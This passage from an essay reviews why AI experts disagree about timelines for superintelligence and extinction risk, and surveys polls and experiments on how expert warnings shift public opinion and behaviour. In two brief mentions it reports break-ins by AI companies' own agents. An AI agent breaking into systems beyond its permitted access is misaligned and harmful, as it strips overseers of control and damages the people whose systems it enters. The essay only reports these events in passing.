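Some disagreements remain when people have the same evidence and answer the same question. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months. He thinks it will be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He changed his mind in about three months, after many debates and after watching AI's progress in fields where answers can be checked.

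Two weeks later, Patel (2026) published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence next year.

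Both men knew about the autumn's proofs and were answering the question about 2029. Financial interest doesn't obviously explain the gap either, because Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, and would gain if investors believed full automation was close.

Two people can also learn the same amount from a result and still disagree. Suppose they both think the mathematical proofs were three times as likely to appear if an intelligence explosion is near as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, someone who gave the explosion a 30 per cent chance beforehand should now give it 56 per cent, while someone who started at 8 per cent should go up to only 21 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an opinion that still looks sceptical may have moved a long way. Erdil's probably has, since an April 2025 episode of Patel's podcast with him was titled "AGI is still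 30 years away".

They could also disagree about how much success in mathematics tells us about AI research, where ideas take longer and cost more to test. Epoch AI's training-method test suggests that the two fields are less alike than Patel thinks, though he could reply that company researchers have far more chips for experiments.

Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that society needs a plan in either case. A headline writer could easily present them as a sceptic and a prophet, but even Erdil expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and fold laundry with a robot at roughly human speed.

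| Explanation | What it predicts | Fit with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distance lends enchantment | Claims become more certain as they move away from the researchers who made them | Good for the coverage of Coxon; doesn't explain why some insiders are so alarmed |
| Certainty trough | Builders doubt the technology, committed users trust it, and rivals doubt it | Good on whether developers can control AI; poor on how capable it will become |
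| Caution after the AI winters | Academics avoid bold forecasts of any kind | Fairly good, but Hinton and Bengio are exceptions |
| Amplification | Famous people and extreme claims get most of the attention | Good for extreme claims on social media; weaker for fame and for newspapers |
| Money and reputation | People's opinions follow their interests | Hard to test; Coxon and Erdil are counterexamples |
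| Unreleased models | Outsiders become more alarmed once they get access | Partial: METR was more impressed by the pace of research but still rated catastrophe unlikely |
| Different questions | Disagreement shrinks when everyone answers the same question | Good for the surveys and for Patel's critic; Erdil and Kokotajlo still differ |

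## How expert judgements affect public opinion

AI researchers are much more hopeful about AI than the public is, which may surprise people who know them mainly from the warnings of September 2026. Those warnings reached an enormous audience, but it isn't clear that they changed many minds, because many Americans had long been uneasy about AI. In a Yahoo/YouGov poll in October 2025, 53 per cent thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity.

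### How far apart experts and the public are

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports two Pew Research Center surveys, one of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and one of 1,013 AI experts between August and October. Pew drew the experts from people who had written papers for, or spoken at, 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 56 per cent expected AI to have a very or somewhat positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public.

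| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm me | 76% | 24% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
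| Highly concerned about biased decisions by AI | 55% | 55% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 57% | 55% |

The experts weren't more optimistic about everything. They were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect AI to take truck drivers' jobs, and they worried just as much about bias and inaccurate information. Both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. The widest gaps in the table are over benefits. A third of the public weren't sure whether AI would help or harm them personally.

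The 56 per cent also depends on who counts as an expert. Among the experts, 63 per cent of men but only 36 per cent of women expected a positive effect. These figures imply that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall share would have been about 50 per cent, still far above the public's 17 per cent. Female experts were also more hopeful than men in the general public (22 per cent). The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as technical research, so many of these experts may never have trained a model.

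A smaller survey found much gloomier experts. For Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public, most of them European, answered questions in 2025. Among the professionals, 46 per cent thought AI's present effect on society was negative, compared with 83 per cent of the public. For the future, the figures were 51 and 77 per cent. Loakman and Lin recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and a website where people swap surveys, so neither group represents a wider population. I wouldn't

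 read much into the professionals being slightly gloomier about the future either, since five percentage points of 76 people is about four people. But the public was again more negative than the professionals, even though 30 per cent of this public worked in technology.

### Hopeful and worried at once

AI specialists are much more hopeful about AI than the public, yet the best-known warnings of extinction also come from them. This is partly because the hopeful specialists and those giving the warnings are different people, but one person can also hold both views.

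A researcher can be more hopeful about AI than her neighbour and also think it more likely to cause human extinction. Suppose she sees a 75 per cent chance that AI makes the country much better off, a 15 per cent chance that it makes little difference, and a 10 per cent chance that it kills everyone. She would tell Pew that she expects a positive effect and tell AI Impacts that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent. Her neighbour puts that chance at 1 per cent, but he expects AI to take his job and fill the internet with rubbish, so he would tell Pew that he expects a negative effect.

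In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 per cent of AI researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

Experts also have more to gain from AI. Three quarters of the experts Pew surveyed expected it to benefit them personally, which is reasonable for people whose skills are in demand because of it. A translator or an illustrator could fully agree with them about what AI will be able to do and still expect to be worse off because of it.

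People can also disagree about how much a risk should count. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how 119 experts and 1,100 members of the public rated statements about AI in ten years' time, such as "knows everything about me". The experts saw less risk and more benefit, and they also gave risk less weight when judging whether a development would be good overall. So even if everyone accepted the experts' risk estimates, some disagreement would remain about values, on which machine learning experts have no special authority.

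### Experiments with headlines and forecasts

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint, made by Lennard and many others, that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, showing warnings to some participants, chosen at random, and not to others, to see whether the warnings changed minds.

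Some participants read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read five about present harms such as bias, and others read five about benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A quarter of a point is what you would get if one reader in four moved up by a point and the rest didn't move, so this is a real but modest effect for a few sentences of text.

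Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracts people from present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. In the third and largest experiment, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Whichever headlines people read, they considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

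This is good evidence that readers can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about editors and politicians, because people can rate every harm highly on a questionnaire, while a newspaper has limited space on its front page and a legislature has time for only so many bills. The critics could therefore still be right that talk of extinction crowds out other subjects in news coverage and lawmaking.

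Experts' forecasts seem to affect people's policy preferences even less than headlines do. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Each of three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and the fourth read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecast groups, taken together, were more concerned about technological unemployment than the fourth. But earlier dates generally didn't make people more concerned than later ones, and no forecast changed their support for a universal basic income, job retraining or limits on automation.

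Oddly, only the most distant forecast, for 2060, significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports the researchers' suggestion that 2060 seemed more credible than a date two years away. The difference could also be chance, since with about 600 people in each group, one result can easily reach statistical significance while two similar ones just miss it. People who dismissed the 2026 forecast were right to, because with less than a month of the year left, AI's effect on employment is still mostly limited to young people starting their careers.

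### Longer arguments

Five headlines are a weak test of how a sustained argument affects opinion. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 people several pages to read. They mainly wanted to know whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that models "think", affects readers' opinions, so some people read a version with such language and others read a version without it. The language made little or no difference.

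Another 97 people read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a more negative view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their answers about AI's effect on society were about 147,000 times more probable if their views had changed than if they hadn't (a ratio called the Bayes factor). This is overwhelming evidence that their views changed, but it doesn't measure by how much.

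The readers' views on whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. More surprisingly, it was unclear whether their views changed on whether people might lose control of AI, the fear at the centre of most warnings about extinction. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about control before and after the reading, so a small change would have been hard to detect. They also compared the 97 readers' answers only with the same readers' earlier answers. Some readers may have guessed what the researchers were looking for and adjusted their answers.

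The same problem affects the most direct evidence on how people's views change when an expert argues in person that AI could cause human extinction. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He gave a 13-minute talk, discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

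The audience estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose by about 6 percentage points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 61 per cent of the audience didn't change their answer. The median rose from about 50 to about 70 per cent, but this overstates how persuasive the event was. People chose from seven wide ranges, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

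| How much people already knew about the subject | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

After hearing one evening's argument, the newcomers in the Harvard audience changed their answers most, and their confidence also rose most. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers. Collins's work on scientific disputes would lead you to expect this pattern, but ten experts is a small sample.

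There was no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may feel they ought to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second, the audience would look more persuaded than it was. People who choose to attend a talk about why AI will kill everyone are also unusually interested in the subject. Before Soares spoke, this audience's median estimate was already ten times that of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

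None of these studies showed people directly opposed expert views, such as Hubinger's estimate next to LeCun's "zero concerns". The Harvard event came closest, but Kestin was there to raise objections rather than to argue for the other side. In a 2014 survey experiment, Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen found that even a small minority of dissenting scientists could considerably weaken Americans' support for environmental policy. If the same is true of AI, a warning should be less persuasive in an article that also quotes a sceptic, and studies of one-sided headlines would overstate the effect on people who follow the whole debate.

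The effect of expert judgements also depends on whether people trust the experts. According to *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Americans think less well of AI scientists than of scientists in general, and their opinion didn't improve between 2024 and 2025. They were most concerned that AI research would have unintended consequences. People with these views may discount researchers' promises but believe their warnings, because the warnings confirm what they already suspected.

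### Opinion before and after September 2026

Coxon's posts and the statements that followed gave far more people the experts' warnings than any experiment could. If the warnings changed public opinion, polls from late September should differ from earlier ones. Unfortunately, most of the polls can't be compared, because pollsters asked different questions. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five of them from 2026:

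| Poll | Dates | Who answered | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 55% stop or slow down |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster | 77% stop or slow down |
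| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI technology is developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |

Differences in wording explain the 22-percentage-point gap in support for slowing down between the CBS and Quinnipiac polls, taken about a week apart, much better than a change in opinion does. Quinnipiac offered to stop or slow development "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives a reason for the delay and implies that it will end. The CBS wording did neither. The share who wanted to stop altogether was 30 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll but 12 per cent in the CBS one, which is why the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* says that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

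Fox's 59 per cent in January came from asking registered voters about the use of AI, while AP-NORC's 64 per cent in September came from asking all adults about its development. Those differences could easily account for the five-point change.

One question allows a comparison over time. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in late September 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34 per cent thought it would do more good than harm. These figures were "little changed" from Quinnipiac's March poll, which came before the summer's break-ins and the September warnings.

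The one matched comparison shows no large effect, but it can't exclude a small one. The September poll has a margin of error of 3.5 points, so if the March poll was about the same size, opinion would have had to move by roughly five points to stand out from sampling error. The question is also poorly suited to detecting the effect of warnings about extinction, because it is about daily life. Someone who read Coxon's posts and became convinced that AI might kill everyone by 2030 could still find AI useful at work, and would have no reason to change their answer.

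The same Quinnipiac poll found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. That is higher than the 53 per cent in the Yahoo/YouGov poll a year before, but this doesn't show that fear rose, because people can be concerned about something they think unlikely, such as a house fire. Asked which concerned them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents doing so. On this point the public is closer to Das and Marcus than to Coxon.

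Even a clear change in public opinion would have been hard to attribute to the experts. The companies' accounts of break-ins by their own agents were still in the news. Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, and President Trump rejected the idea within days. OpenAI announced its mathematical results and released GPT-6 Astra the same month, and Democrats were using Trump's resistance to regulation against Republicans in the midterm election campaign. Some of these events could have moved opinion in opposite directions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans in the AP-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast.

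A longer series of identical questions is more informative about how opinion moves. Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. These are the shares who were more concerned, from a chart by the Pew Research Center:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
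| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Almost the entire increase came between 2022 and 2023. During that time Hinton left Google and hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for the first time, so the increase can't all be attributed to the experts. Since then the figure has hardly moved, although the warnings have become more frequent and the systems far more capable. Young adults are an exception, as their concern has kept rising.

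One possible reason is that most people who were open to worrying about AI had already started by 2023. Another is that the question allows only three answers, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is terrified now would give the same answer both times. The Pew Research Center (2026) last asked the question on 22–28 June, about ten weeks before Coxon's posts. Asking it again soon would give a much better comparison than any poll so far, especially if Pew can survey the same people and ask whether they had heard the warnings.

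### What people do about it

Becoming more worried about AI doesn't seem to make people use it less. In June, Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026) reported that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots, up from 33 per cent two years earlier. Only 16 per cent expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40 per cent expected a negative one. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Pew changed its question about chatbots this year, so the rise may not be exactly 16 points. But about one in four people now use them every day, which suggests that distrust isn't keeping people away.

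An experiment with parents suggests why people use a technology they think is harmful. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child's schoolwork. Parents who offered enough actually got the subscription, and the others got money instead. All the parents read that students write better while using AI. A randomly chosen group also read about a field experiment in which students who had used AI for a semester scored nearly 20 per cent lower on a later quantitative reasoning test taken without it.

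The parents believed the warning, and their estimates of AI's effect on thinking skills fell by 0.43 standard deviations compared with the other group's, a large change for one sentence and a short explanation. Yet they were willing to pay about as much as before. Parents did offer over 60 per cent more when Bursztyn and colleagues asked them to imagine that 80 per cent of teenagers in their state used AI, instead of 20 per cent.

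The warning did make more parents favour a ban. Of those who read it, 57 per cent would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 per cent of the others. Parents can consistently want a ban and still buy AI for their own children. A parent who thinks AI weakens children's reasoning may buy it because her son would otherwise get worse marks than his classmates, and a ban would remove that disadvantage. Companies that say they would slow down if their rivals did are describing the same problem. A stronger warning, based on a wider body of research, did reduce what parents would pay, but they still offered more when more of their children's peers used AI.

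Employers' behaviour also changed less than their opinions. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes an experiment in which some employers received information about automation. The share planning to adopt AI rose by 9.4 percentage points, but the number of employers advertising jobs over the following months hardly changed. The study followed them only until August 2025, so it may have missed later hiring cuts by firms that adopted AI.

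The parents' support for a ban rose by 13 points, while the people in Menon and Zhang's experiment didn't change their minds about policy. The parents may have responded more because they read about a measured harm to children like theirs and had a simple remedy to consider. Menon and Zhang's participants read a prediction about the whole economy, and it isn't obvious that a basic income or retraining would solve the problem. If that explanation is right, an expert who wants to change policy should describe a specific harm and a rule that would prevent it, and spend less time discussing when AGI will arrive.

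AI regulation already has plenty of public support. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 per cent of Americans wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that the government should make keeping AI under human control a priority, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. People can easily agree with such proposals in a poll, where they don't have to give anything up or choose between regulation and cheaper housing or health care. They also don't know whom to trust to handle AI. Three quarters have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and when AP-NORC asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent chose the Democrats, 21 per cent chose the Republicans, and 39 per cent said neither could be trusted to do it well.
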